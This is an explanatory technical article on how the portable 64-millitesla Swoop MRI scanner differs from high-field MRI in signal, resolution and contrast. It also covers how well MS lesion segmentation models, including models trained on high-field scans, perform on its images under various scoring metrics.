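# Portable low-field MRI and AI models trained on high-field scans

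## How a 64-millitesla scanner differs from a hospital MRI scanner

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a magnet and radio waves to make pictures of the inside of the body. Most hospital scanners have a field of 1.5 or 3 tesla, and "high-field MRI" here means those machines. "Ultra-low-field MRI" means a field below 0.1 tesla, or 100 millitesla. The Swoop, a portable head scanner from the American company Hyperfine, works at about 64 millitesla, roughly a fiftieth of the field of a 3-tesla machine. It rolls to the bedside and runs from a wall socket. About 90% of the world's people lack access to MRI, according to *Low‐field MRI* (Arnold, Freeman and colleagues, 2022). A scanner that needs no special room could reach some of them.

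Hospitals and laboratories also have many models that analyse brain scans, for example by outlining a tumour, measuring the hippocampus or counting multiple sclerosis lesions. Developers trained most of them on high-field images, because those were the images they had. These models will also produce an output for a Swoop scan, even if the scan doesn't contain enough information to support it. It is therefore unclear how much of any output comes from the patient and how much from the brains in the training data. The physics of the scanner determines what information a portable scan contains.

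### From magnet to image

*Low-field and portable MRI technology* (Kravchenko, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps that produce an MRI signal. First, the main magnet acts on the hydrogen nuclei in water and fat, each of which behaves like a tiny magnet. Slightly more of them line up along the field than against it, and this small excess gives the tissue a weak magnetisation. Next, a coil sends a short radio pulse at hydrogen's resonant frequency, which tips the magnetisation onto its side. After the pulse stops, the magnetisation keeps rotating, and this induces the raw signal, a voltage in a receiving coil around the head.

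The scanner locates the source of the signal using another set of coils, the gradients, which make the field slightly stronger on one side of the head than on the other. Nuclei in a stronger field rotate faster, so the frequency and phase of the signal depend on where it came from. The scanner stores its measurements as a grid of spatial frequencies, called k-space. A Fourier transform turns this grid into a picture made of voxels, which are small boxes of tissue with one number each.

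After a pulse tips the magnetisation, it grows back along the main field with time constant T1. The sideways signal fades with time constant T2 as the nuclei drift out of phase with one another. Both constants differ between tissues, and the timing of the pulses and the recording determines which difference appears in the image.

A T1-weighted scan makes white matter brighter than grey matter and leaves the fluid around the brain dark. A T2-weighted scan makes fluid and swollen or damaged tissue bright. FLAIR is a T2-type scan with an extra pulse that cancels the signal from fluid, so a lesion beside a fluid-filled ventricle stands out. Diffusion-weighted imaging (DWI) is sensitive to how freely water moves. A fresh stroke appears bright because water moves less freely there.

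### The Swoop and its settings

A hospital scanner usually weighs over 5 tons, according to Arnold and colleagues, and needs two dedicated rooms with reinforced floors and shielding against outside radio signals. Its superconducting magnet also needs cryogenic cooling. The Swoop has a permanent magnet, which needs no coolant or current. According to Hyperfine's *AI-Powered Portable MRI System Specification Summary*, the current version weighs about 1,400 pounds (635 kg), draws at most 950 watts, and has a built-in partial radio shield and a head coil with eight receiving channels. The US FDA (2025) cleared this version for the head only and lists its nominal field as 64.9 millitesla.

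The current scan types, with Hyperfine's nominal times for axial slices, are these:

| Scan | Time (min:s) | Voxel (mm) | Voxel volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (standard) | 3:30 | 1.6 × 1.6 × 5 | 12.8 |
| T1 (grey/white) | 5:10 | 1.6 × 1.6 × 5 | 12.8 |
| T2 | 6:10 | 1.3 × 1.3 × 5 | 8.5 |
| Fast T2 | 2:30 | 1.6 × 1.6 × 5 | 12.8 |
| FLAIR | 9:40 | 1.5 × 1.5 × 5 | 11.3 |
| Fast FLAIR | 6:20 | 1.7 × 1.7 × 5 | 14.5 |
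| DWI | 8:40 | 2.2 × 2.2 × 5 | 24.2 |
| Fast DWI | 5:50 | 2.4 × 2.4 × 6 | 34.6 |

The Swoop's voxels are narrow within the slice and long across it. *Low‐field MRI* (Marques, Simonis and Webb, 2019) cites the T1-weighted protocol of the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large research archive of brain scans. That protocol collects 1.2 mm cubic voxels in 9 minutes. A standard Swoop voxel has about seven times the volume.

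The scan settings change with the software, so Swoop images vary slightly between versions. For the preceding version, Hyperfine's *AI-Powered Portable MRI System Specification Summary* lists a single FLAIR scan of 7 minutes 10 seconds with voxels 1.7 mm across, and a standard T1 scan 40 seconds longer than the current one. In both versions, the scanner's own deep-learning reconstruction processes the image before any outside model receives it.

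### Why the image is noisier

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the strength of the measured signal divided by the spread of the random noise. If repeated readings from a patch of tissue average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the SNR is 10.

The signal falls with the square of the field, B₀, because it is proportional to the product of two quantities that each scale with B₀, as Wald explains in *Signal & Noise Considerations Across B0s*. The first is the magnetisation, which shrinks because a weaker field lines up a smaller excess of nuclei. The second is the nuclei's rotation frequency, which is 42.6 MHz per tesla, or 128 MHz at 3 tesla and 2.7 MHz at 64 millitesla. By Faraday's law, the voltage in a coil is proportional to how fast the magnetic field through it changes, so slower rotation produces a smaller voltage.

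Noise falls as well, but less steeply. It comes from the random thermal motion of charges in anything with electrical resistance, and its voltage grows with the square root of that resistance. The wire of the coil has resistance. So, in effect, does the patient's head, because salty tissue conducts. Marques and colleagues give the scaling for each. Coil resistance grows as B₀^½, since current at higher frequencies crowds into the surface of the wire, and body resistance grows as B₀². That leaves two limiting cases:

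- If the body is the main source of noise, the noise voltage goes as √(B₀²) = B₀, and SNR goes as B₀²/B₀ = B₀.
- If the coil is the main source, the noise voltage goes as √(B₀^½) = B₀^¼, and SNR goes as B₀²/B₀^¼ = B₀^(7/4).

At fields this low, the signal-to-noise ratio rises with roughly the 7/4 power of field strength, according to *In vivo T1 and T2 relaxation time maps of brain tissue* (O'Reilly and Webb, 2021), which used a custom-built 50-millitesla scanner.

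A 3-tesla field is about 47 times as strong as a 64-millitesla field. For voxels of the same size and scans of the same length, the portable scanner's SNR is therefore lower by a factor of about 47 under the linear law and 47^(7/4), or about 840, under the 7/4 law.

The true figure lies between 47 and 840. The higher figure treats the coil as the main source of noise at both fields. That makes it too high, because by Wald's account body noise takes over above about 50 MHz, and a 3-tesla scanner operates at 128 MHz. The figure of 47 is too low because it leaves out coil noise at 2.7 MHz. *Tackling SNR at low-field* (Webb and O'Reilly, 2023) reports that with the best low-field coils, the body accounts for about 35% of the total resistance. The noise is then √(1/0.35), or 1.7, times what the body alone would produce, so the loss is about 80-fold. Those coils are laboratory designs wound from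 special wire. The Swoop instead uses an array of small loops, and Webb and O'Reilly knew of no comparison between such arrays and a single good coil.

Larger voxels make up much of this shortfall because signal grows with the volume of tissue in each voxel. A 12.8 mm³ voxel has 12.8 times the signal of a 1 mm³ voxel, which reduces the shortfall from a factor of 47–840 to a factor of about 4–66.

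Averaging repeated scans helps far less. The signal adds up while the noise partly cancels, so N scans improve SNR by only √N. Closing a 3.7-fold shortfall, the bottom of that range, takes about 13 repeats, or more than an hour of five-minute scans. A 66-fold shortfall would take about 4,300 repeats, or about 15 days.

T1 is shorter at low field, so the magnetisation recovers sooner and the scanner can pulse more often, which makes up for some of the lost signal. Marques and colleagues assumed a 3/2 power dependence on field strength and calculated that, with the best timing for each field, the effective power drops to between 0.90 and 1.04 for brain contrast. However, their review covers scanners of 0.25 to 1 tesla, and small portable magnets cannot get the full benefit. Webb and O'Reilly explain that a larger low-field scanner can also reduce noise by recording a narrower band of frequencies.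 A portable one mostly can't, because its field is uneven and a narrower band would blur and distort the image.

### What a 5-millimetre slice does to a 3-millimetre lesion

Large voxels are more likely to contain two tissues. The value of such a voxel falls between the values of the two tissues, an effect radiologists call partial volume.

A lesion 3 mm thick might have a brightness of 150 in tissue with a brightness of 100. On a scan with 1 mm slices, it can fill three slices at full brightness. In a single 5 mm slice, it fills at most three fifths of the thickness, so the voxel's brightness is 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 100 = 130. If the lesion straddles two 5 mm slices, with 1.5 mm in each, both voxels have a brightness of 115. If the noise has a spread of 10, the difference in brightness between the lesion and its surroundings is five times that spread in the thin slices, three times in the single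 thick slice, and one and a half times when the lesion straddles two thick slices. Whether the lesion falls within one thick slice or straddles two depends only on the position of the patient's head.

This also causes errors in measured size. If a program labels a voxel as lesion when its brightness exceeds the halfway mark of 125, it will measure the centred lesion as 5 mm thick, two thirds more than its true thickness, and miss the straddling lesion.

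Jordanova, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *In vivo quantitative MRI*, saw this effect when they used a Swoop to measure T1 and T2 in ten healthy volunteers with 5 mm slices. The volunteer with the smallest head had lower values for the fluid in the ventricles than the others. This was probably because a larger share of the voxels in small ventricles also contain brain tissue, which makes a difference in anatomy look like a difference in the fluid.

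### Why the contrast changes

More scanning time could in principle repair noise and blur. It would do nothing for contrast, because T1 itself depends on the field.

Jordanova and colleagues marked small patches of grey and white matter by hand to get their values at 64 millitesla. O'Reilly and Webb measured three volunteers for each of their brain values at 50 millitesla. For 3 tesla, *Fast whole brain relaxometry with Magnetic Resonance Spin TomogrAphy in Time-domain (MR-STAT)* gives averages over 49 people, 39 of them patients with neurological disease. All times are in milliseconds:

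| Source | Field | T1 grey | T1 white | T2 grey | T2 white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordanova and colleagues | 64 mT | 377 | 254 | 105 | 81 |
| O'Reilly and Webb | 50 mT | 327 | 275 | 102 | 102 |
| *Fast whole brain relaxometry* | 3 T | 1,086 | 658 | 74 | 48 |

Measured T1 values depend considerably on the method used. *Towards a barrier-free anthropomorphic brain phantom for quantitative magnetic resonance imaging* collects published 3-tesla values ranging from 700 to 1,700 ms for white matter and from 1,000 to 1,800 ms for grey matter. The effect of field strength is more consistent. At low field, T1 drops to about a third of its 3-tesla value, and the difference in T1 between grey and white matter shrinks from about 430 ms to between 50 and 120 ms. T2 changes much less.

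O'Reilly and Webb trace this to the movement of water molecules. T1 recovery requires magnetic fluctuations near the frequency at which the nuclei rotate. Water that sticks briefly to proteins and membranes moves slowly, and slow movement produces more fluctuation at 2.7 MHz than at 128 MHz, so brain tissue recovers faster in the weak field. T2 depends mostly on fluctuations that don't have to match a particular frequency, so it barely changes with field strength. The fluid around the brain contains very little protein, and Marques and colleagues report that its T1 does not discernibly change with field strength.

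So the field shortens T1 greatly in some tissues and not at all in others, and this is what defeats any simple correction. Consider a basic T1-weighted scan that pulses every 500 ms. Between pulses a tissue recovers a fraction 1 − e^(−500/T1) of its magnetisation, and its brightness follows that fraction. With Jordanova and colleagues' values at 64 millitesla, the MR-STAT values at 3 tesla, O'Reilly and Webb's 3,695 ms for fluid at both fields, and everything else equal, brightness on a scale of 0 to 100 comes out like this:

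| | White matter | Grey matter | Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 T | 53 | 37 | 13 |
| 64 mT | 86 | 73 | 13 |

Suppose a program rescales the low-field image so that white matter and fluid match their 3-tesla values. Grey matter would then have a value of 46 instead of 37. A nonlinear rescaling could correct this, but it would also widen the narrow gap between grey and white matter and amplify the noise in that range.

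Rescaling brightness also cannot separate two voxels that are equally bright at low field but would differ at 3 tesla, because it gives equal inputs equal outputs. For example, a low-field voxel with 83% white matter and 17% fluid has a brightness of 73, the same as pure grey matter. At 3 tesla, the mixed voxel would have a brightness of 46 and the grey matter 37. A neural network can do better because it also uses the surrounding shapes. But when those shapes determine its answer, the answer depends partly on what brains usually look like.

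A mild version of this failure occurred in both sets of low-field measurements. O'Reilly and Webb, and later Jordanova and colleagues, automatically sorted voxels into tissues by their relaxation times. Neither group could separate grey matter from white matter by T2, so both had to treat them as one tissue.

### Acquisition shift

The differences described so far all come from the scanner. *Acquisition shift* occurs when a model's inputs differ from its training data because the scanner makes images differently, even if the people scanned are the same. A change of population, such as running a model on infants after training it on older adults, is a separate problem. Researchers can isolate acquisition shift by scanning the same person in a portable and a high-field scanner close together in time (paired scans). The brain is then practically the same in both scans, so any large difference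 in the model's output has to come from the images or the model. On the Swoop, the shift has four parts, which cause errors in different ways.

A network trained on clean images learns that an abrupt local change in brightness usually marks a boundary or a lesion, but in a noisy image such changes also occur by chance. Standard MRI images show the size of the signal without its sign, so noise always raises the average brightness in weak areas, as Wald points out. Where the true signal is zero and the noise has a spread of 10, the average reading is about 12.5. As a result, fluid on a FLAIR scan, which should be nearly black, looks grey.

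Problems caused by low resolution are harder to notice. Many analysis programs first resample every scan to 1 mm cubes. This splits one Swoop voxel into about thirteen smaller ones, which puts the image in the format the network requires but does not restore the missing detail. The scan's true resolution may also be coarser than its nominal voxel size. The cortex is only a few millimetres thick, so a 5 mm slice can average its edge away. If a model still draws a crisp edge there, much of that edge must come from the training data.

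Differences in contrast can lead a network to label tissue incorrectly with high confidence. In the worked example, grey matter had a brightness of 46 after rescaling, which a network trained on 3-tesla scans would associate with white matter containing a little fluid. Such errors can also be systematic, repeating in the same direction across patients, in which case averaging over many patients does not remove them.

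An uneven magnetic field distorts the image, because the scanner calculates position from frequency, and frequency depends on the local field. The displacement equals the field error divided by the gradient strength, so an error of 20 microtesla with a gradient of 10 millitesla per metre shifts tissue by 2 mm in the image. Webb and O'Reilly consider the uneven field of small scanners arguably as great a challenge as their low SNR, because the head lies so close to the inner surface of the magnet. Distortion also affects volume measurements. A 2% stretch in each of three directions makes a structure appear about 6% larger, however well a model outlines it.

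According to the FDA's summary, the Swoop's software corrects for distortion and uneven coil sensitivity, but motion artefacts and "zipper" artefacts, which are lines of interference across the picture, can remain. The scanner is more open to interference because it has no shielded room, and its ten-minute FLAIR scan gives the patient time to move. A network trained on few images with such lines is unlikely to have learned to ignore them. One advantage of the weak field is that distortion around metal implants shrinks in proportion to field strength, as Marques and colleagues note.

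### How researchers score the results

Studies of portable MRI report results using a handful of standard scores, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

The Dice score measures how much two segmentations overlap. A segmentation labels the voxels that belong to a structure or lesion. The score is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of both volumes, and it ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If a model outlines 8 ml of lesion, an expert outlines 10 ml, and the outlines share 6 ml, the Dice score is 2 × 6/(8 + 10) = 0.67.

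The same misplacement lowers the Dice score more for small structures than for large ones. A cube 30 voxels wide, shifted by one voxel, still scores 0.97 against its original position, but a cube 3 voxels wide scores only 0.67 after the same shift. A low Dice score for small lesions can therefore mean either a slight misplacement or a real failure.

For volumes, it is important to distinguish correlation from agreement, which means closeness in absolute terms. Suppose three patients have lesion volumes of 10, 20 and 30 ml on high-field scans, and a model gives 5, 10 and 15 ml on their portable scans. The correlation is 1 because the values rise together in a straight line, but agreement is poor because each of the model's volumes is half what it should be.

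The intraclass correlation, a common measure of agreement, is roughly the share of the variation in the data that comes from real differences between patients. For these three patients, the absolute-agreement form is 0.46. The consistency form, which ignores a constant offset between the two methods, is 0.80, so the same data can look mediocre or good depending on which form is used.

Bland–Altman limits show how far two methods disagree, in the units of the measurement. They are the mean difference between the methods, plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. In the example the differences are −5, −10 and −15 ml, with a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 5, so the limits run from about −20 to 0 ml. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should fall within the limits, though three patients are far too few for a real estimate. For a doctor with one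 patient this is usually the most useful of the scores, because a model may rank a hundred people well and still be 20 ml out on that patient.

Other scores compare whole images, and researchers use them when a model turns a low-field image into one that resembles a high-field scan. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is calculated from the mean squared error (MSE) between the model's output and a reference image. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, it equals 10 × log₁₀(1/MSE) decibels. An error of 0.1 at every voxel gives an MSE of 0.01 and a PSNR of 20 dB, and halving the error at every voxel adds about 6 dB.

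The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images window by window, scoring how well they match in average brightness, spread of brightness and pattern, and then averages the window scores. Identical images score 1. If a window has the same average brightness and spread in both images but the patterns correlate at 0.5, it scores about 0.5.

SSIM and PSNR depend heavily on which voxels are scored, so they can be used to compare two models only if both were scored over the same region. *Augment to Augment* (Zimmermann, 2025) reports results for a model that converts Swoop images into 3-tesla-like ones. Over the whole image, the model's outputs had an SSIM of 0.823 and a PSNR of 23.0 dB. Within the brain alone, the same outputs had a lower SSIM, 0.715, but a higher PSNR, 30.0 dB.

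Small lesions have little effect on either score. A round lesion 3 mm across occupies about 14 mm³ of a brain of roughly 1.2 million mm³. If a model with a PSNR of 30 dB erased that lesion completely, creating a brightness error of 0.3 in each of its voxels, the PSNR would fall by less than 0.01 dB.

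## Multiple sclerosis lesions: six segmentation methods tested on portable scans

In multiple sclerosis (MS), the immune system attacks myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. The damage leaves lesions in the brain's white matter, which appear as bright patches (white matter hyperintensities) on a FLAIR scan. Neurologists use the number, size and position of these lesions to diagnose the disease and judge whether a treatment is working. The lesions range from 2 mm across to merged areas of more than 20 ml, so a scan with 5 mm slices often shows only some of a patient's lesions.

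### A 3-tesla program on 64-millitesla scans

Arnold, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity of portable low-field magnetic resonance imaging for multiple sclerosis lesions*, recruited 36 adults with known or suspected MS and gave each a 3-tesla scan and a Swoop scan on the same day. They analysed 33 after dropping one patient whose portable scan had a bad artefact and two whose lesions did not meet the diagnostic criteria. Hyperfine helped fund the study and employed one of its authors.

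Two specialists read the portable scans first, so that the 3-tesla images could not influence them. At least one of them found a lesion in 31 of the 33 patients, a sensitivity of 94%. This test is lenient because finding one lesion per patient is enough. Since all the patients had MS, it also does not measure how often a reader would see lesions in a healthy brain. The smallest lesion the readers could find averaged 5.7 mm across on the portable scans and 2.1 mm at 3 tesla. The largest lesions measured about 15 mm on both.

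Resolution seems to be the main reason why small lesions disappear. In ten patients, the largest lesion stood out from the surrounding white matter about as much at 64 millitesla as at 3 tesla, although the images were noisier. In another patient, a lesion of 3 × 4 × 5 mm was invisible on a single portable scan but appeared when the researchers averaged three or more scans, moving the head between scans so that the slices cut the lesion in different places. That patient's eight scans took 48 minutes in total. A program that outlined this lesion from one scan would have had to rely almost entirely on its training.

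Arnold and colleagues then ran the same segmentation program, MIMoSA, which was built for 3-tesla images, on both sets of scans. According to *Automated segmentation of multiple sclerosis lesions, paramagnetic rims, and central vein sign*, MIMoSA takes local features of each voxel from the T1-weighted scan, the FLAIR scan and the relation between the two. It then applies logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. At both field strengths, the researchers labelled every voxel with a probability above 0.2 as lesion.

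Total lesion volumes from the two scanners correlated at 0.89, and their averages, 13.5 ml on the portable scans and 11.9 ml at 3 tesla, did not differ significantly. But the limits of agreement ran from −19.0 to 15.9 ml, so the two measurements for an individual patient could differ by more than the average total lesion volume.

The published averages and spreads show how both results can be true. The standard deviation of the volumes was 16.5 ml at 3 tesla and 10.2 ml on the portable scans. The best straight line for predicting the portable volume therefore has a slope of 0.89 × 10.2/16.5 = 0.55, and it has to pass through the two averages, which gives

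portable volume ≈ 7.0 ml + 0.55 × (3-tesla volume).

On this line, 2 ml of lesions at 3 tesla corresponds to about 8 ml on the portable scan, four times as much, and 40 ml corresponds to about 29 ml, over a quarter less. These overestimates and underestimates largely cancel in the average, and neither lowers the correlation. Random measurement error would flatten the slope somewhat in any study, but it would also have made the portable volumes more spread out, and they were less spread out. Arnold and colleagues found the same pattern directly. The difference between a patient's two volumes correlated at 0.74 with their average.

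Veins accounted for much of the excess. Blood in the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein along the top of the brain, appears bright on the Swoop's FLAIR images but not at 3 tesla (an example of acquisition shift), and MIMoSA labelled it as lesion. Everyone has these veins, which may be why the line starts at 7 ml instead of zero. MIMoSA also mislabelled the pineal gland and bright artefacts near the surface of the brain.

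The two segmentations overlapped poorly, with a mean Dice score of 0.23. In three patients, all with low lesion volumes, they had no true lesions in common. MIMoSA did better on large lesions. Its portable segmentations picked up 93% of the lesions over 1 ml, but 36% of the areas over 1 ml that they marked as lesions matched nothing at 3 tesla. All these figures treat MIMoSA's 3-tesla output as the truth, including its mistakes.

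### Reference labels drawn on the portable scans

In *Portable Ultra-Low Field MRI Deep-Learning Algorithms for White Matter Lesion Segmentation*, Thommana, Donnay and colleagues (2026) used hand-drawn labels instead. They had same-day 3-tesla and Swoop scans from 104 adults with known or suspected MS, all from one centre. They kept 20 pairs for training and tested six methods on the other 84.

Two raters worked together to outline every lesion they could see on the portable FLAIR scan, and they checked each one against the 3-tesla scan to avoid counting things like bright veins as lesions. The models aren't penalized for missing lesions that the portable scan doesn't show. This is fair, since they can only be expected to find what is in the image, but it means their scores don't account for the lesions that the scanner failed to capture.

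The portable scans missed many lesions. In five patients whose lesions were separate enough to count, the 3-tesla labels contained 126 lesions and the portable labels captured 51 of them, or 40%. The portable labels captured 78% of the lesions larger than 0.05 ml but 7% of the smaller ones. A lesion of 0.05 ml is equivalent to a sphere about 4.5 mm across, or three to four of the Swoop's FLAIR voxels. The diagnostic criteria for MS count lesions from 3 mm upwards, which includes some in the smaller group.

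The share of lesions included in the portable labels also varied with position. The labels included 40 of 64 lesions beside the ventricles, but only 8 of 41 in the deep white matter, 3 of 16 next to the cortex, and none of the five in the corpus callosum, cerebellum and brainstem. This is a problem for diagnosis, which normally requires lesions in more than one region.

Yet total lesion volumes from the portable and 3-tesla labels had a correlation of 0.96, because a few large lesions make up most of the total. The portable volumes were on average 1.7 ml higher, probably because thick voxels exaggerate lesion edges. The median Dice score between the two sets of labels was only 0.32. So careful human labelling also produced a high correlation and a low overlap, even though the labellers mistook no veins for lesions.

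### What each method learned from

Thommana and colleagues ran two of the six methods, MIMoSA and WMH-SynthSeg, without modification. MIMoSA kept its weights from 3-tesla scans. WMH-SynthSeg is a neural network trained on simulated images of widely varying contrast and resolution.

They trained the other four themselves using nnU-Net, a program that sets up and trains a U-Net to suit a given set of images. A U-Net is a neural network that shrinks an image in stages to take in its wider context, then enlarges it again to label each voxel. Two of the four learned only from the 20 labeled portable training scans, one using FLAIR alone (nnU-Net-FL) and the other using FLAIR and T1-weighted scans together (nnU-Net-FL/T1).

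The last two, PLAn-FL and PLAn-FL/T1, started from high-field scans. PLAn stands for "Pseudo-Label Assisted nnU-Net", and a pseudo-label is a label drawn by a program instead of a person. *Pseudo-Label Assisted nnU-Net enables automatic segmentation of 7T MRI* (Donnay, Dieckhaus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for 7-tesla MRI, where labelled scans were also scarce. The researchers first trained a network on 3-tesla scans, with labels from an older program called C-DEF. They then kept the network's weights, except those in the final layer, and continued training on only five hand-labelled 7-tesla scans.

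In this second stage, the network has to adapt to the new images without losing what it learned about lesions. Donnay and colleagues therefore changed the weights in steps a hundredth of the usual size and stopped after 125 rounds of training instead of 1,000. On eight patients whose scans were not used in training, the finished network's Dice score against hand-drawn labels was 0.86, compared with 0.72 for a network trained only on the five 7-tesla scans. The second stage also seems to have corrected some errors in the pseudo-labels, since the finished network separated brain from skull better than the software that produced those labels.

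For the portable version, Thommana and colleagues coarsened the 3-tesla scans to voxels of 1.7 × 1.7 × 5 mm, close to those of the Swoop. The network therefore learned from lesions at roughly the right resolution before it had to handle the noise and contrast of a 64-millitesla scan. A researcher also corrected the C-DEF labels by hand where necessary.

Both stages used the same 20 people, but the high-field stage probably added lesions to the training data, because the 3-tesla labels include many that nobody could see on the portable scans. A network that has learned to mark barely visible lesions at 3 tesla might go on marking them at 64 millitesla, where they don't show up in the image. The refinement on portable scans is meant to prevent this.

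### The results

The table gives medians per patient. The reference labels had a median volume of 4.17 ml.

| Method | Learned from | Dice | Volume (ml) | Lesions found | False lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMoSA | 3-tesla scans | 0.20 | 18.93 | 71% | 82 |
| WMH-SynthSeg | Simulated images | 0.29 | 7.70 | 67% | 10 |
| nnU-Net-FL | 20 portable scans | 0.43 | 1.58 | 50% | 0 |
| nnU-Net-FL/T1 | 20 portable scans | 0.44 | 1.26 | 50% | 0 |
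| PLAn-FL | 20 3-tesla scans, then 20 portable scans | 0.55 | 2.89 | 60% | 1 |
| PLAn-FL/T1 | 20 3-tesla scans, then 20 portable scans | 0.53 | 2.46 | 58% | 1 |

The mean Dice scores put the methods in the same order: 0.24 for MIMoSA, 0.30 for WMH-SynthSeg, 0.41 for nnU-Net-FL and 0.50 for PLAn-FL.

MIMoSA found the largest share of the lesions, but only by labelling four and a half times as much tissue as the raters did. Its volumes correlated with the reference at 0.41, well below the 0.89 in the 2022 study. There are several likely reasons. The 2022 study compared MIMoSA's low-field volumes with its own high-field volumes, so any structure it mislabelled at both field strengths would have raised the correlation. Its patients also seem to have had more lesion tissue, and it used Pearson correlation, which gives great weight to a few patients with very large volumes. The 2026 study used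 rank correlation, which limits the influence of such patients.

The nnU-Net models, by contrast, marked almost nothing that wasn't a lesion, but they missed half of the lesions and drew the others too small. Adding the high-field stage raised the share of lesions found from 50% to about 60%, but also added roughly one false lesion per scan. Some of these may be real lesions that were too faint for the raters to draw.

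The comparison between PLAn and nnU-Net is the cleanest in the study, because they used the same patients, portable labels and type of network, and differed mainly in the high-field stage. The gap between PLAn and the two unmodified programs is harder to interpret. PLAn learned from the same raters who drew the test labels, on scans from the same centre, so part of its lead could come from matching their habits. WMH-SynthSeg was not trained on their labels, and its developers did not design it specifically for MS. The study also did not test PLAn without the refinement, so it did not directly measure how much the 20 portable scans contributed.

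Adding T1-weighted scans made no significant difference to either nnU-Net or PLAn, although a second type of scan usually helps at 3 tesla. Thommana and colleagues take the result to mean that T1 contrast at 64 millitesla adds no information about lesions, which would fit with how T1 differences shrink at low field. But 20 scans is a small training set for learning to combine two kinds of image, so a larger one might still show a benefit.

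The scans also date from 2021 to 2024 and come from several versions of the Swoop's software. *Improvements in ultra-low field portable MRI and applications for Multiple Sclerosis*, by Traboulsee, Balaji and colleagues, reports that the software's image reconstruction has since improved, so the models may do better or worse on newer images.

### What a Dice score of 0.50 means for small lesions

A Dice score of 0.50 can describe quite different segmentations. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of marked voxels that are truly lesion and the share of true lesion voxels that are marked. A model scores 0.50 if both shares are 50%, but also if 85% of the voxels it marks are correct and it marks only 35% of the true lesion voxels. In the typical PLAn-FL segmentation, the two shares were 71% and 50%.

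The Dice score also barely reflects how well a model finds small lesions, because it pools all the voxels in a scan. If a patient has one lesion of 4 ml and ten of 0.05 ml, a model that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the other ten has a Dice score of 2 × 4/(4 + 4.5) = 0.94.

For a single small lesion, however, 0.50 can be a good result. A lesion of about 0.05 ml might fill a block of 2 × 2 voxels in one Swoop slice. A method that draws this block one voxel (1.7 mm) to the side scores 0.50, and one that draws it in the neighbouring slice scores 0, even though a neurologist might be satisfied to know roughly where the lesion was.

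Counting lesions gives a better idea of what gets missed. PLAn-FL found a median of 60% of the lesions labeled on the portable scans. In the five patients examined, those labels included 40% of the lesions visible at 3 tesla. If both figures held for the same patients, the model would find about a quarter of the lesions visible at 3 tesla. This estimate is rough because the five patients were not typical.

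Models also miss small lesions on conventional scans. Basit, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models*, tested nnU-Net on two public collections of high-field scans, resampled to 1 mm voxels. It detected 82% and 88% of the lesions over 0.4 ml, but only 61% and 54% of those between 0.01 and 0.1 ml, and 10% and 5% of those below 0.01 ml. In two patients whom they examined closely, the Dice score for the whole scan was around 0.78 although the model missed small lesions. At high field, detection dropped sharply below about 0.01 ml, but the limit is higher on the portable scans, where even human raters captured very few lesions below 0.05 ml.

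*Deep Learning-Based Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation at 7 Tesla* reports mean whole-scan Dice scores at high field of 0.66 for nnU-Net with FLAIR alone and 0.72 with a second type of scan. PLAn-FL scored lower, at 0.50, but the scanner is not the only reason, because the high-field networks trained on far more scans.

### How well people agree with each other

The 2026 study can't show what Dice score two people would get if each outlined the same portable scans alone, because its raters drew the labels together. That score would help in judging PLAn. If it were 0.55, PLAn would already agree with a rater about as well as another rater does, but if it were 0.80, PLAn would still be far below human agreement.

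Other evidence suggests that people would disagree a fair amount. *UNISELF* notes that manual outlines of MS lesions vary between raters even on ordinary scans. Arnold and colleagues had two readers measure lesion diameters separately. The intraclass correlation between the readers was 0.91 for the largest lesion on each portable scan and 0.66 for the smallest. The figures at 3 tesla were no better, at 0.77 and 0.62. However, readers who agree on a lesion's width could still draw its outline differently. Each reader also chose which lesion was the smallest, so the two may have measured different lesions.

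The Hospitalist reported on a blind comparison, funded by Hyperfine, in which two raters looked for MS lesions on portable scans. Both did well beside the ventricles, with few false positives, but marked more false lesions next to the cortex and in the deep white and grey matter. The raters in the 2026 study avoided this problem by checking the 3-tesla scan, which a clinic with only a Swoop would not have.

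Thommana and colleagues also had a neurologist rate the segmentations for 24 patients on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced them. Both PLAn models had a median rating of 4, WMH-SynthSeg had a median of 3, and MIMoSA averaged about 2. The neurologist was one of the two people who had drawn the reference labels, so these ratings are not a fully independent check.

### Why lesion volume still tracks disability

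The study compared lesion volumes with two measures of disability. The Expanded Disability Status Scale (EDSS) runs from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean greater disability. On the Scripps Neurologic Rating Scale, lower scores mean greater disability. Volumes from every method except MIMoSA were significantly associated with both measures, before and after adjusting for age.

After this adjustment, each extra millilitre of lesion was associated with an EDSS score 0.060 points higher using the 3-tesla labels and 0.051 points higher using the portable labels. The difference was 0.076 points for PLAn-FL, 0.106 for nnU-Net-FL and 0.128 for WMH-SynthSeg. For MIMoSA it was 0.019, with a confidence interval that included zero.

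These associations can hold despite poor overlap because the regression uses only each patient's total volume, so a false lesion on the left can make up for a missed one on the right. If a program measured exactly half of every patient's true volume, the slope would double but the statistical significance would stay the same. Something like this probably happened with nnU-Net-FL, whose median volume was less than half the reference and whose slope was about twice as steep.

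WMH-SynthSeg has a steep slope for another reason. Its volumes were too high overall and covered too narrow a range. It measured between 5.7 and 11.3 ml for the middle half of patients, compared with 1.2 to 9.6 ml on the reference labels. A given difference in disability therefore corresponds to a smaller difference in measured volume.

Its lesion volumes may also partly reflect the size of the ventricles. Many of its errors came from labelling too much tissue around them. The ventricles widen as the brain shrinks, which tends to happen in more disabled patients, so a program that labels a rim around them could track disability without measuring lesions at all. The regressions adjusted only for age, so they don't rule this out.

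The associations are also too small to be much use for assessing an individual patient. Based on the slope for the portable labels, a patient with 10 ml more lesion tissue than another would be expected to score about half a point higher on the EDSS, while scores in the test group ranged from 0 to 7.

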